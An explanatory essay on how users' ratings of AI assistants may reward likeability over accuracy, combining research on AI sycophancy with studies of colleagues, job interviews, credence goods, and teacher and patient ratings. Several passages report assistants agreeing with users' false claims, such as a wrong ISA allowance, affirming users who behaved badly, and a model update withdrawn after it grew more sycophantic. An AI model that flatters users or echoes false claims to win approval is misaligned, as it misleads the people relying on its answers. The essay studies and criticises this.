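# Likeability and competence in how users judge and keep AI assistants

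## What does it mean for liking to stand in for competence?

People judge those who work for them partly by the quality of the work and partly by how pleasant they are to deal with. They notice pleasantness at once but often learn about quality late or never, so they may judge the work by how much they like the person. Researchers have long studied this among colleagues and professionals. The same question now arises for AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because the companies behind them rely on users' ratings to improve their products.

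Suppose a British saver asks an assistant how to invest her "£25,000 annual ISA allowance". An ISA is an individual savings account, which shelters savings from tax. A person may pay in at most £20,000 a year, so her figure is wrong. She gets two answers and has to pick the better one. One opens with congratulations on planning ahead, then gives a cheerful plan for splitting the £25,000 between cash and shares. The other is two flat sentences stating that the allowance is £20,000 and that she should pay in no more than that. Since she does not know the allowance, she can compare the answers only on tone, detail and how well each fits what she already believed, and the wrong answer does well on all three.

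The two answers are invented, but the British consumer organisation Which? put the question to six AI tools in September 2025. It was one of 40 questions on money, law, health and travel, and *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* describes the results. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax authority's rules. Assistants have improved since, and a current one may well catch the error, but the saver would still find it hard to tell a good answer from a bad one.

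### Liking, warmth, competence and sycophancy

*Liking* is a person's overall positive feeling toward a colleague or an assistant, apart from the quality of the work. Psychologists distinguish it from respect. *Two dimensions of interpersonal attitudes* (Wojciszke, Abele and Baryla, 2009) reports four studies in which liking depended more on "communal" qualities, which concern goodwill toward others, and respect more on "agentic" ones, which concern getting things done. According to *Liking goes from the perceiver's self-interest, but respect is socially shared* (2014), people agree more about whom they respect than about whom they like, because liking someone depends mostly on how that person affects our own interests.

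A colleague who takes one side in a quarrel usually annoys the other side, but an assistant can side with everybody because it talks to each user separately. Naveed and Fain (2026) tested for this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* by giving a model the same conflict from each party's point of view and counting how often it cleared both of blame.

*Warmth* is the impression that someone is friendly and means well. In *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007) argue that people meeting a stranger need to know whether the stranger intends good or ill (warmth) and whether the stranger can act on that intention (competence). Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, apply the idea to language models, the systems underneath AI assistants. They define a model's warmth as the degree to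 which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. Tone, empathy and validation convey it. Warmth is one cause of liking, but a user may also like a flatly worded answer because it agrees with her.

*Competence* is the ability to do the task well. For an assistant's factual answers the usual measure is accuracy.

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when the facts or good judgement do not warrant it. The cheerful ISA answer is sycophantic in two ways, since it accepts a false figure and adds praise. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that agreement and praise can each occur without the other. A model can also validate a user by contradicting her. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that she did what was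 right for her.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement more narrowly, as echoing a user's false claim when the model would otherwise have answered differently. To apply this definition to the ISA case, one would have to ask the assistant directly what the allowance is. If it gave the correct figure, its earlier agreement was deference; if it did not, the error was ignorance. This distinction would help an engineer find the cause, but the saver sees the same two answers either way, so the broader definition suits a study of ratings better.

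### Tone and content can vary separately

In the ISA example, the friendly answer is wrong and the plain one is right, but it could easily have been the other way round. A warm and accurate answer might tell the saver it was sensible to ask before paying anything in, give the £20,000 limit, and help them decide where to put that much. A cold and sycophantic answer might be just a table allocating £25,000 across five funds.

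Cheng and colleagues asked 804 people to each imagine being in one of four personal disputes, adapted from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each participant then read a reply that either affirmed or faulted their conduct, in either a warm or a neutral style, and the experiment covered all four combinations. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the team started with affirming replies by OpenAI's model GPT-4o, had the model rewrite each one to reach the opposite verdict in the same style, and then had it recast both versions in the tone of a close friend without changing the content. Affirming content strengthened people's belief that they had been in the right by about two points on a seven-point scale, and made them less willing to apologise or make amends. Tone had no significant effect on either.

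Cold sycophancy also appears outside such designs. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a news article on the same research, quotes a model's reply to a user who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. It begins "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" and continues in the same academic register. The reply doesn't sound like flattery, which may make it more effective. In Sun and Wang's *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with an assistant that either moved toward their opinion or stayed balanced, and either complimented them or kept a neutral tone. Moving toward the user's opinion raised trust when the tone was neutral and lowered it when the assistant also gave compliments. Participants found the assistant that did both less authentic. This is one experiment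 on one matter of opinion, but it suggests that a rule against gushing would miss a good deal of sycophancy.

A single answer can also be both warm and accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses to be warmer while preserving their meaning and facts. The instructions in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), call for empathy, reassurance and an inclusive "we", and for leaving code, equations and quotations unchanged. When the researchers trained five models on the rewritten responses, error rates on factual and medical questions rose by about 7.4 percentage points on average. They also trained copies of three of the models on cold rewrites, and these largely kept their accuracy or improved on it. A writer can therefore vary warmth and accuracy independently within an answer, but a developer who trains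 a model for warmth may unintentionally make it less accurate.

### What developers collect

The saver's choice between two answers is one of several signals companies gather. A *user rating* is a user's stated approval or disapproval, given as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a score, or a vote between two answers. *Retention* is whether users come back or stay subscribed, which companies usually measure as a daily or weekly return rate. An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares their behaviour or ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as the measures the company looks at in these tests before releasing a model.

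Developers also use some of these signals in training, adjusting a model to produce more of whatever scored well. OpenAI did this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in an April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic.

These signals record what a user thought or did, usually within seconds or days of an answer, but not whether the answer was correct. A saver who pays too much into an ISA because of a wrong answer may not find out until much later. In laboratory studies, participants often say whether they would use the assistant again, but this stated intention may differ from actual retention.

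### A simple model of a rating

A short equation helps to keep the pieces apart:

rating = wL × L + wQ × c × Q + noise

L is how much the user likes the answer, from 0 to 1, for its tone, its praise or its agreement with her. Q is the answer's accuracy, 0 if it is wrong and 1 if it is right. *Checkability*, c, is how much of the difference between a right and a wrong answer the user can see when she gives the rating, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The liking weight, wL, is how far the rating moves when only the answer's pleasantness changes. The accuracy weight, wQ, is how far the rating moves when only the answer's visible correctness changes. Noise covers mood, haste and stray clicks.

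Suppose the saver cares twice as much about accuracy as about pleasantness, so wL = 1 and wQ = 2. The pleasant wrong answer has L = 1 and Q = 0, and the plain right one has L = 0 and Q = 1. If she can check everything (c = 1), the wrong answer scores 1 and the right answer scores 2, so she picks correctly. If she can see only a fifth of the difference in accuracy (c = 0.2), the wrong answer still scores 1 but the right one scores 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. She then picks the wrong answer, even though she still cares twice as much about accuracy. These numbers are invented for illustration.

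More generally, the pleasant wrong answer wins whenever wL is larger than wQ × c, or equivalently when c is below wL / wQ, which is 0.5 here. Economists use the term credence goods for services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. For these, c stays near zero, so even a very large accuracy weight has little effect.

Collecting more ratings does not help. Noise in one person's rating may favour the right answer, but across ten thousand raters the noise averages out and leaves a steady gap of 0.6 in favour of the wrong one.

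The equation simplifies in at least two ways. It adds liking and visible accuracy as if they were independent, although a good impression of one quality tends to raise ratings of unrelated ones (the *halo effect*). It also doesn't account for a saver who is certain that the allowance is £25,000. She would count the correction as an error, which is worse than being unable to check it, so her c would have to be negative.

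### Three claims about liking

If a pleasant answer gets a higher rating than an equally accurate plain one, people explain the difference in three ways and often confuse them.

One explanation is that users want pleasantness for its own sake. Someone talking through a bad week may value kindness as much as information, and a patient helper makes even a tax question less of a chore. If so, the rating reflects a real benefit, and its worst flaw is that it combines that benefit with accuracy in a single number.

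It can also mean that liking is a fair clue to competence. An adviser who listens closely, for example, probably catches more mistakes. How good the clue is depends on the task. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) gave 400 US residents ten tokens each and let them send any number to another player, described as a human or an AI agent. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and under the rules the other player would decide how much to return. Participants sent an average of 6.3 tokens to players described as wanting what was best for the participant and 4.2 to players described as wanting what was best for themselves. Skill made less difference, with 5.6 tokens sent to players rated 10/10 and 4.9 to those rated 1/10. Giving more weight to intentions was reasonable in that game, because the sender's money depended on whether the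 other player chose to return it, which is far more a matter of intent than skill. Competence matters more when a user asks about an ISA allowance, because good intentions don't correct a wrong figure. Liking can also be a less reliable clue with an assistant, because a developer can change its tone with a line of instructions, and the results of Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in some models more warmth goes with less accuracy.

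The remaining explanation is that liking replaces competence in the judgement. The saver tries to decide which answer is right, finds this too hard, and instead decides which one she likes, without noticing the switch. Someone using liking as a clue to which answer is right should stop on learning that the clue is worthless, but the saver would not think to stop, because she doesn't realise she is judging by liking.

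Ordinary ratings cannot separate these explanations because all of them produce a positive wL, but experiments could. Each test below compares two versions of an answer with the same facts, one warmer than the other.

| Test | If users want liking for itself | If liking is a clue | If liking replaces the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters judge accuracy only | No difference | Warmer version seems more accurate | Warmer version seems more accurate |
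| Raters judge accuracy only, knowing that a coin toss set the tone | No difference | No difference | Warmer version still seems more accurate |
| Raters learn that both versions are correct, then give an overall rating | Warmer version keeps its lead | Lead disappears | Lead shrinks or disappears |

Whether liking is a fair clue to competence is a separate question, and it depends more on the assistants than on the raters. To settle it, experts would have to check a random sample of real answers and see whether the better-liked ones are more often right. More than one explanation may hold at once, and how much each contributes may vary with the task.

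Existing studies answer this only in part. Cheng and colleagues found that people who received affirming replies placed 6 to 8 per cent more trust in the model's capability and reliability, which a taste for pleasant company would not predict by itself. But the affirming replies also gave a different verdict, and someone who already believes he was in the right has some reason to think an adviser who agrees with him is a good one. Naveed and Fain found that participants were less satisfied with an assistant instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and trusted it less, than with the same model without those instructions. Taste could explain the lower satisfaction more easily than the lower trust. The participants were discussing matters of opinion, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, where there was no clearly right answer for them to overlook.

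## Do people pick likeable colleagues over competent ones?

Unlike the saver with the ISA question, an office worker can watch a colleague's work for years and hear what other people think of it. If people relied on liking only when they had no better evidence, they should mostly stop relying on it among colleagues. They still do so to some extent, though how much depends a good deal on what they stand to lose.

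### Competent jerks and lovable fools

In June 2005 Tiziana Casciaro of Harvard Business School and Miguel Sousa Lobo of the Fuqua School of Business published "Competent Jerks, Lovable Fools, and the Formation of Social Networks" in *Harvard Business Review*. According to the magazine's summary, which the Australian news site Crikey quoted, the evidence came from 10,000 work relationships in five organisations. The number of employees must be far smaller, because a relationship is a pair of people, and an office of 50 in which everybody reports on everybody else yields 2,450 relationships.

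The article sorts colleagues into four types, which Amble (2005) reprinted in *Congeniality vs capability*. The competent jerk knows a lot but is unpleasant to deal with, and the lovable fool knows little but is a delight to have around. The lovable star is both able and likeable, and the incompetent jerk is neither. As one would expect, lovable stars were in demand with everyone and incompetent jerks with no one. When people needed help with a job and had to choose between the two qualities, they tended to go to the more likeable colleague over the more capable one.

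Most people insist that they would rather have a competent colleague than a likeable one, but they gravitate toward those whose company they enjoy, according to *A perfect working team is more than a set of great CVs*, an article Arab News reprinted from INSEAD, the business school Lobo had since joined. Some may say so because it is the respectable answer. Others may mean it and believe that the people they like are also the competent ones.

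### When competence stops counting

Casciaro and Lobo (2008), in *When Competence Is Irrelevant*, found that a colleague's competence made almost no difference to whether people chose to work with them if they disliked the colleague, but mattered more if they liked them. This is subtler than the popular version of the research, which is that people prefer fools they like to experts they don't. The study used data on who works with whom in a young computer technology company, among the staff of an academic institution and in a large information technology corporation.

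The employees in the 2008 study cared about skill when choosing among colleagues they liked, but not among those they disliked. This differs from ordinary favouritism, in which a manager gives her friends an advantage but may still count skill equally for everyone.

The rating equation in the previous section adds liking and visible competence together. To fit the 2008 result, one would have to multiply them, so that competence counts only in proportion to liking:

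score = wL × L + wQ × L × Q

Here L and Q are the colleague's likeability and competence, each from 0 to 1. This example uses the same invented weights as before, wL = 1 and wQ = 2, and assumes that everyone can see exactly how competent everyone else is (c = 1).

| Type | L | Q | Score if the two add | Score if they multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable star | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Competent jerk | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
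| Lovable fool | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Incompetent jerk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If likeability and competence add, the competent jerk ranks above the lovable fool. If they multiply, the competent jerk ranks no higher than the incompetent one, even though nobody doubts his skill. The saver picked the wrong answer because she couldn't see that it was wrong, so better information would have helped her. Someone who avoids a competent jerk may already know how good he is, in which case more information wouldn't change the choice.

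Casciaro and Lobo concluded that people appear to need to actively like a colleague, rather than just not dislike them, before they seek out what that colleague knows. An organisation may therefore be paying for expertise that hardly anyone uses.

Network data from a single point in time can't show whether liking came before consulting, since people may grow fond of colleagues they already consult. Casciaro and Lobo (2015), in *Affective Primacy in Intraorganizational Task Networks*, followed the employees of one small organisation for three years. Their statistical method builds on the social relations model, which separates three effects that a raw correlation combines: some people rate everyone generously, some people get high ratings from everyone, and some pairs get on well. They also distinguished how much an employee enjoys dealing with a colleague from how useful she judges that colleague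 to be for her assigned tasks.

Over time, liking a colleague influenced how useful people judged that colleague to be. It also influenced who went on to work with whom, partly in ways that neither perceived usefulness nor the organisation's formal structure could explain. An employee may sincerely say she consults a colleague because he is useful, but her liking for him may already have shaped that judgement. This would explain much of the gap between what people say they want in a colleague and whom they actually consult.

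One small organisation is weak evidence for a general rule, and the order of events doesn't rule out a common cause. A colleague's quick thinking may make them exciting to talk to in the first week and useful by the second month. Excitement also mattered more than mere pleasantness in forming ties. In the article that Arab News reprinted, Lobo says that passive contentment would not lead him to seek someone out to deal with challenges. If that holds more widely, a colleague who is simply agreeable gains less than the phrase "lovable fool" suggests.

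Liking may also have less influence on judgements of competence when everyone can see the results. In *What are my friends really like?*, Silver, Yu and colleagues had 142 people in 30 groups of friends play an online escape room, a team puzzle game with a storyline. Participants rated each other a week before the game, straight after it and again a week later. Those who had liked a teammate more beforehand raised their ratings of that person's sociability. Competence ratings instead rose more for teammates whom participants saw as similar to themselves and for those who had performed better in the game. However, few friends who sign up for a game together are likely to dislike each other much, so the study provides little evidence about competent jerks.

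### What changes when money depends on the choice

Belmi and Pfeffer (2018), in *The effect of economic consequences on social judgment and choice*, think psychologists have overstated how much warmth matters to people. In most experiments on social judgement, people assess strangers, face no consequences if they are wrong, and look good for preferring the nice person. Belmi and Pfeffer expected people to care more about competence under what they call reward interdependence, where a person's pay depends partly on how well others do.

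One set of three studies had 993 participants in all. The first was a survey of people in real work groups. Those whose rewards depended more on their colleagues thought about potential colleagues in a more calculating way, and people who thought that way tended to value competence over sociability.

The other two were experiments. *When People Would Rather Work with Competent Jerks Than Likable Fools* (Andrews, 2018) gives the figures. In one, 443 working adults imagined that they were investment bankers choosing among job applicants. Overall, 77 per cent preferred a highly competent applicant who was not very warm or sociable, and 23 per cent preferred a very sociable one who was not very competent. Among those told that their pay would depend partly on the team, 83 per cent preferred the competent applicant, compared with 71 per cent of those paid only for their own performance.

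In the other experiment, Stanford students believed they would spend a good deal of time over five weeks with a real partner in a series of paid lab studies. When pay was shared, 72 per cent chose competence over sociability, compared with 41 per cent when pay was individual. Sharing pay made a difference of 31 percentage points for the students, compared with 12 for the working adults who imagined being bankers. The comparison is loose because students and working adults differ in many ways, but it makes sense that people would find a hypothetical jerk easier to put up with than one they expect to see every week.

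Low stakes alone can't explain why competence counted for so little with disliked colleagues in the 2008 network study. The participants were employees choosing whom to deal with in their own jobs, which is why Belmi and Pfeffer treat the study as an exception to their complaint about judgements that have no consequences.

Three other differences may help explain the discrepancy. The experimenters told participants that one candidate was highly competent, which colleagues usually have to work out for themselves. The unsociable candidate was also milder than a disliked colleague, since "not very warm" describes many people whom nobody dislikes. Finally, participants made one deliberate decision, whereas employees decide whom to approach many times a day, often without noticing.

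Other research on deliberate selection is consistent with Belmi and Pfeffer's findings. Derfler-Rozin, Isaakyan and Park (2022), in *Swiftly judging whom to bring on board*, found that a prospective teammate's apparent competence affected predictions of how well they would do the task, while apparent warmth affected predictions of how they would treat others. The predictions about the task had more influence on selection. People who choose a teammate deliberately seem to prioritize how well that person will do the work, but they still have to predict this from an impression.

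### What the task calls for

Higher stakes can also make warmth more valuable, if the danger is that a partner will cheat. Matej Hrkalovic, Li and colleagues tested this in four online studies (*Task affordances affect partner preferences*, 2025), recruiting 1,021 people and analysing the answers of 897.

Each participant learned about one of two games. In the trust game, both players receive ten units of money and may pass any number to the other, and every unit passed grows by a fifth. Each player ends up with 12 if both pass everything and 10 if both keep everything. A player who keeps everything while the partner passes everything gets 22, so the partner's honesty matters a great deal. In the puzzle game, the players pool their money and each tries to solve one problem from an intelligence test. They each take half the pool if both succeed and a quarter if only one does, and they lose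 it all if both fail. Neither player can profit from cheating the other, so ability decides the outcome.

In one of the studies, 225 people chose the most essential trait for a partner from a list of ten. The results for the three traits most relevant here are below.

| Trait chosen as most essential | Trust game | Puzzle game |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy, honest, truthful | 50% | 8% |
| Intelligent, creative, resourceful | 16% | 60% |
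| Agreeable, interpersonally warm | 12% | 3% |

Psychologists usually group honesty and agreeableness under warmth, but these participants distinguished between them. Even in the trust game, about four times as many chose honesty as agreeableness. The distinction matters for sycophancy because a flatterer is agreeable without being truthful.

When participants then chose partners from written profiles, they followed the same pattern. In a study with 203 people, each additional unit of perceived trustworthiness multiplied the odds of selection by 3.2 in the trust game, while perceived competence had no clear effect. In the puzzle game, each additional unit of perceived competence multiplied the odds by 3.4, and perceived trustworthiness made no difference.

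The last study, with 223 participants, used profiles of real people and paid participants a bonus based on how those people had behaved or performed. In the puzzle game, average payoffs were 5.1 units with the partners participants chose and 1.5 with those they turned down. In the trust game, the averages were closer, at 5.6 and 4.9.

That is an encouraging result about human judgement, but the profiles made the choice easy by stating how kind or how good at reasoning each candidate was. Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues acknowledge that real encounters are less clear-cut. People can evidently choose competence when somebody labels it, but in most workplaces they have to infer it from clues, including how much they like the person.

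### Is liking a bias or a clue?

Managers also tend to give higher performance ratings to subordinates they like. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between rater liking and performance ratings* (Sutton, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013) pools results from studies of this link. A correlation between liking and ratings, however strong, cannot show that managers are biased. A manager may overrate a subordinate because she likes him, or she may like him because he does good work and saves her trouble. Being likeable may even improve his work, if colleagues tell him things they would not tell a competent jerk.

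Job interviews offer a cleaner test, because the interviewer forms an impression before the work begins. Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi (2009), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, pooled studies of how candidates present themselves, including their use of impression management, which is any behaviour, honest or not, that aims to control how others see a person. Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, report that the 2009 paper found a correlation of 0.47 between impression management and interview ratings, but only 0.15 with ratings of job performance. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, about 22 per cent for the interview and 2 per cent for the job.

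These figures may mean that interviewers give candidates far more credit for a good impression than their later work justifies. Some of that credit could be deserved, since 0.15 is still above zero and some jobs, such as sales, require the skills that make a good impression. But the 0.15 for job performance also comes from ratings, so part of it may reflect how well employees charmed the people rating them. Counts of sales or errors would be a safer measure of performance.

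Peck and Levashina analysed 18 articles covering 8,635 people and separated two kinds of tactic. Self-focused tactics, such as talking up one's abilities, are meant to make a person look competent. Other-focused tactics include flattery, doing favours and adopting the other person's opinions, so they closely resemble sycophancy in AI assistants. Self-focused tactics correlated at 0.24 with interview ratings and 0.18 with job ratings, though the second figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Other-focused tactics correlated more strongly with job ratings (0.25) than with interview ratings (0.17).

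They propose that a supervisor can check a boast against months of work but can't check flattery, which makes no claim about the work and raises her rating by making her like the employee. The rise from 0.17 to 0.25 is modest and the margins of error overlap slightly, so it is weak evidence. It is harder to dismiss the finding that flattery still raised ratings among supervisors who had plenty of chances to see the employee's work. An employee who is considerate toward his boss may really be a better employee, though, and in some jobs that must be true.

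Impression management had a stronger effect on interview ratings when the rater was its target than when the rater was a third party watching. This may point to a bias, because if charm were just a good clue to ability, an observer should be able to pick it up too. But an interviewer also has more to do than an observer, and may have less attention left for separating the charm from the answers.

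Self-focused tactics had a weaker effect in real hiring (0.16), where the stakes are higher, than in mock interviews and experiments (0.28). This would be expected if interviewers take more care when the result affects them. Other-focused tactics were, if anything, slightly more effective in real hiring (0.20 against 0.15). Higher stakes may make people want competence more without making them better at resisting flattery.

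Even when choosing a chief executive, boards may favor the person they like. Chicago Booth's *Don’t Be Blinded by Charm . . . a Caution on Hiring* describes research by Steve Kaplan and Morten Sørensen, who found that interpersonal skills carry a different weight in hiring decisions than in identifying candidates. In earlier work on companies financed by buyout funds, Kaplan, Sørensen and Mark Klebanov found that skill at execution was strongly correlated with success. Kaplan says he does not know whether boards are making a mistake, since they may have good reasons not to want a jerk in charge. He advises choosing on execution first, then using likeability to decide among the remaining candidates.

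That order of priorities fits the rest of the evidence. Liking a colleague probably tells people something about that colleague, but the interview studies suggest that people infer more from it than they should.

### From colleagues to AI assistants

The effect of stakes should partly carry over to assistants. Someone asking about her own savings could lose money on a wrong answer, much like the students under shared pay, so she should give accuracy more weight. But higher stakes raise the accuracy weight, wQ, without changing checkability, c. In the ISA example, with a liking weight of 1 and c at 0.2, her accuracy weight would have to rise from 2 to more than 5 before she picked the right answer. The participants in the partner-choice experiments didn't need this increase, because somebody had told them who was competent.

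Rating an answer also has lower stakes than using it. A saver who pays too much into an ISA may get into trouble with the tax authority, but nothing happens to her if she gives a thumbs-up to the answer that misled her. By Belmi and Pfeffer's reasoning, warmth should have the most influence on judgements like that thumbs-up. She might give competence far more weight when choosing an assistant to trust with her tax return, so she could rate one assistant more highly and choose another.

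Dislike may also keep people from using competent AI assistants. If users stop consulting an assistant that irritates them, they no longer benefit from its accuracy, just as people who avoid a competent jerk at work don't benefit from his knowledge. A developer who wants people to benefit from correct answers therefore has a reason to care about likeability beyond keeping customers. The effect could be stronger than in an office, because users can usually switch to another assistant in seconds, while people often have to deal with colleagues they would rather avoid. It could also be weaker, because much of the discomfort of asking a disliked colleague for help comes from facing a person who may think less of you for asking.

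The interview studies also suggest comparing a user who rates an assistant to the interviewer rather than the onlooker, because she is nearly always the person the assistant has just been praising or agreeing with.

Other reasons for favouring a likeable colleague mostly don't apply to an assistant. Someone who will spend five weeks working beside a partner can reasonably give up some competence for better company, but a user can close the window. Colleagues also hear about each other's successes and blunders, so they can check their own impressions, while a user mostly sees only her own conversations.

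Colleagues also return favours. A person who likes you is more likely to cover for you when you are ill or support you for a promotion, so people choose likeable colleagues partly to secure future help. An AI assistant can't return these favours, and it will answer questions whether or not the user has been friendly, so users don't have this reason to choose a likeable one.

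## What do clients' ratings track when they cannot check the work?

People usually hire a doctor, a lawyer or a financial adviser because they can't do the work themselves, and often they can't judge it either. They still rate these professionals, and in a few fields researchers have compared the ratings with a separate measure of how good the work was.

### Search, experience and credence goods

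Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a chair, before paying for it, but an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only by using it. Phillip Nelson drew this distinction in 1970, and Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use.

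Repairs are the standard example of work that clients can't check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, begin with the advice to have a mechanic put the replaced part in the boot. Without that part, an owner whose car runs again can't tell whether the mechanic fitted a new one, or whether the car needed it. The mechanic may have done unnecessary work or charged for work he didn't do. If he did too little, the car may still run for a few months. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. Doctors are harder to talk into surgery, though they may also be healthier.

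Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that economists use the term "credence good" in two ways. It can mean a good whose buyers don't know what they need but do notice how well things turn out, or one, such as organic food, whose buyers know what they want but can't see whether they got it. The saver with the ISA question has some of both problems, because she doesn't know what a good answer would contain and won't notice a bad outcome unless the tax authority writes to her.

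Reputation deters a seller from doing bad work only if customers discover it while he can still lose business. Suppose a mechanic can make an extra £50 by skimping on a repair, but would lose £200 of future business if the customer found out. If half his customers find out, he loses £100 of business on average for each £50 gained, so skimping leaves him worse off. If only a fifth find out, he loses £40 on average and makes £10 overall. Reputation is also a weaker deterrent when faults appear late, because a part that fails after two years may have failed for reasons unrelated to the repair. In medicine, even good treatment often fails, so a bad result is weak evidence against the doctor.

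Concern for reputation can also lead an honest expert to give bad advice. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite work by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki on "bad reputation", in which an honest mechanic may avoid recommending an expensive repair that a car needs because a dishonest one would recommend it too.

Most of this theory concerns experts who cheat for profit. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, an expert behaves honestly if the right treatment costs him no more than the wrong one, and an assistant gains nothing by misstating a tax allowance. But if a developer keeps whatever users rate highly, pleasant errors survive even when nobody means to cheat, because users don't mark them down.

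### Where an assistant's tasks fall

Most of what people ask of an assistant mixes the three kinds.

| Task | Closest class | What the user can judge | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording an email | Search | Tone and clarity, on reading it | Little |
| A recipe | Experience | Taste, after cooking | Whether the leftovers are safe to keep for a week |
| Code that runs | Experience | Whether it works on the cases tried, within minutes | Security holes and rare errors |
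| A legal opinion | Credence | Clarity and apparent thoroughness | Whether it is right |

The class also depends on the user. A lawyer can check much of a legal opinion by reading it, while someone who has never programmed may not know how to test code.

Whether a user can check the work also depends on when she rates it. If she clicks thumbs-up as soon as a recipe appears, she hasn't tasted the dish and knows little more about it than the saver knows about her allowance, although she will be able to judge it by dinner time. Asking for a rating that early makes the answer harder to check and can turn an experience good into something close to a credence good.

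### Teachers

Students usually rate university teachers in the last weeks of a course. They can tell whether the lectures were clear, but not yet how much of the material they will remember.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, compared students' ratings of their teachers with later learning for 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy assigns students to teachers at random in its core courses, so popular teachers can't attract better students. Everyone taking introductory calculus sits the same exams, and each teacher marks one question for all the students, so lenient teachers can't inflate their own students' grades. The students must then take further courses that build on calculus.

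Carrell and West estimated how much better or worse each calculus teacher's students did than expected from their backgrounds, both in calculus and in later courses. Teachers with higher ratings tended to have students who did better in calculus (a rank correlation of 0.36) but worse in later courses (−0.31). The teacher with the lowest estimate for later courses ranked sixth on ratings.

Students' ratings therefore tracked how well a teacher got them through the current course, the part of the teaching whose results they could see, rather than charm alone. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced teachers may stick closely to the exam, which all the teachers see in advance, while experienced ones teach more broadly. Teachers with more than three years' experience did have weaker results in calculus and stronger ones later.

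The teachers with good later results may owe them to students who did badly in calculus and then worked harder the next year to make up for it. The effects are also small. A teacher one standard deviation better than average raised results by about 0.05 standard deviations, which in calculus came to roughly 0.6 per cent of the marks. In the main estimate, the negative link between success in calculus and success later was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The evidence that high ratings were no sign of lasting learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that popular teachers do damage.

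Many universities have compared students' ratings of teachers across sections of one course that share an exam, though few assign students to sections at random. A 1981 review by Peter Cohen reported an average correlation of 0.43 between ratings and learning, and defenders of student ratings have cited it ever since. Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argue that small studies inflated this figure. Some compared only five sections, where chance alone can produce a correlation of 0.9, and journals are more likely to publish striking results.

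Uttl and colleagues gathered 97 such studies and found an average correlation of 0.23, which fell to about 0.1 when they corrected for the excess of small studies with large effects. Among the 34 studies that controlled for students' prior knowledge or ability, the corrected estimates ranged from −0.06 to 0.08. Uttl and colleagues suggest that universities that care about learning may want to stop using ratings to measure teaching.

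But a low correlation may reflect other influences on exam results as much as flaws in the ratings. At the Air Force Academy, calculus teachers differed by about 0.05 standard deviations in their effect on exam results, while classes of 20 differed by about 0.25 for other reasons, such as which students were in them. Even ratings that measured teaching perfectly would therefore correlate at only about 0.2 with a class's results. In the later courses, where teachers differed more, the maximum would be about 0.5, so a correlation of 0.1 could be half of the maximum or a fifth of it. These other influences are a less convincing explanation for the near-zero estimates from studies that allowed for ability, though those studies also disagreed considerably with one another.

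### Doctors

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) found that the most satisfied patients had a death rate 26 per cent higher than the least satisfied. This is the best-known finding on patients' ratings and one of the easiest to misread. The study used two years of survey data on each of 51,946 American adults, including their ratings of their care from zero to ten, and tracked deaths among more than 36,000 of them to the end of 2006. The result led Advisory Board (2012), a health-care research firm, to ask whether satisfaction is a good proxy for quality.

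One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests, drugs and operations the patients don't need. But sick people see doctors more often, may come to value them more, and are more likely to die. The survey included questions about people's health, but a questionnaire can't capture everything about how ill someone is.

The size of the effect also fits undetected illness better than unnecessary treatment. In a response to the study, quoted on the website MetaFilter in *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, the physician Brenda Sirovich noted that the most satisfied patients had only 12 per cent more hospital admissions. Most treatment isn't fatal, so if unnecessary treatment were killing these patients, one would expect a bigger difference in treatment than in deaths. Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, also gave methodological reasons to think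 the result might be spurious. The study is therefore poor evidence that pleasing patients harms them.

Other reports since the 1980s have linked high patient satisfaction with better health outcomes, according to The PCC's *Patient Satisfaction and Quality of Care*, although the link remains in dispute. Hospitals with better Facebook ratings have also had fewer readmissions. Patients know when they have to return to hospital, so one would expect ratings to reflect this kind of failure.

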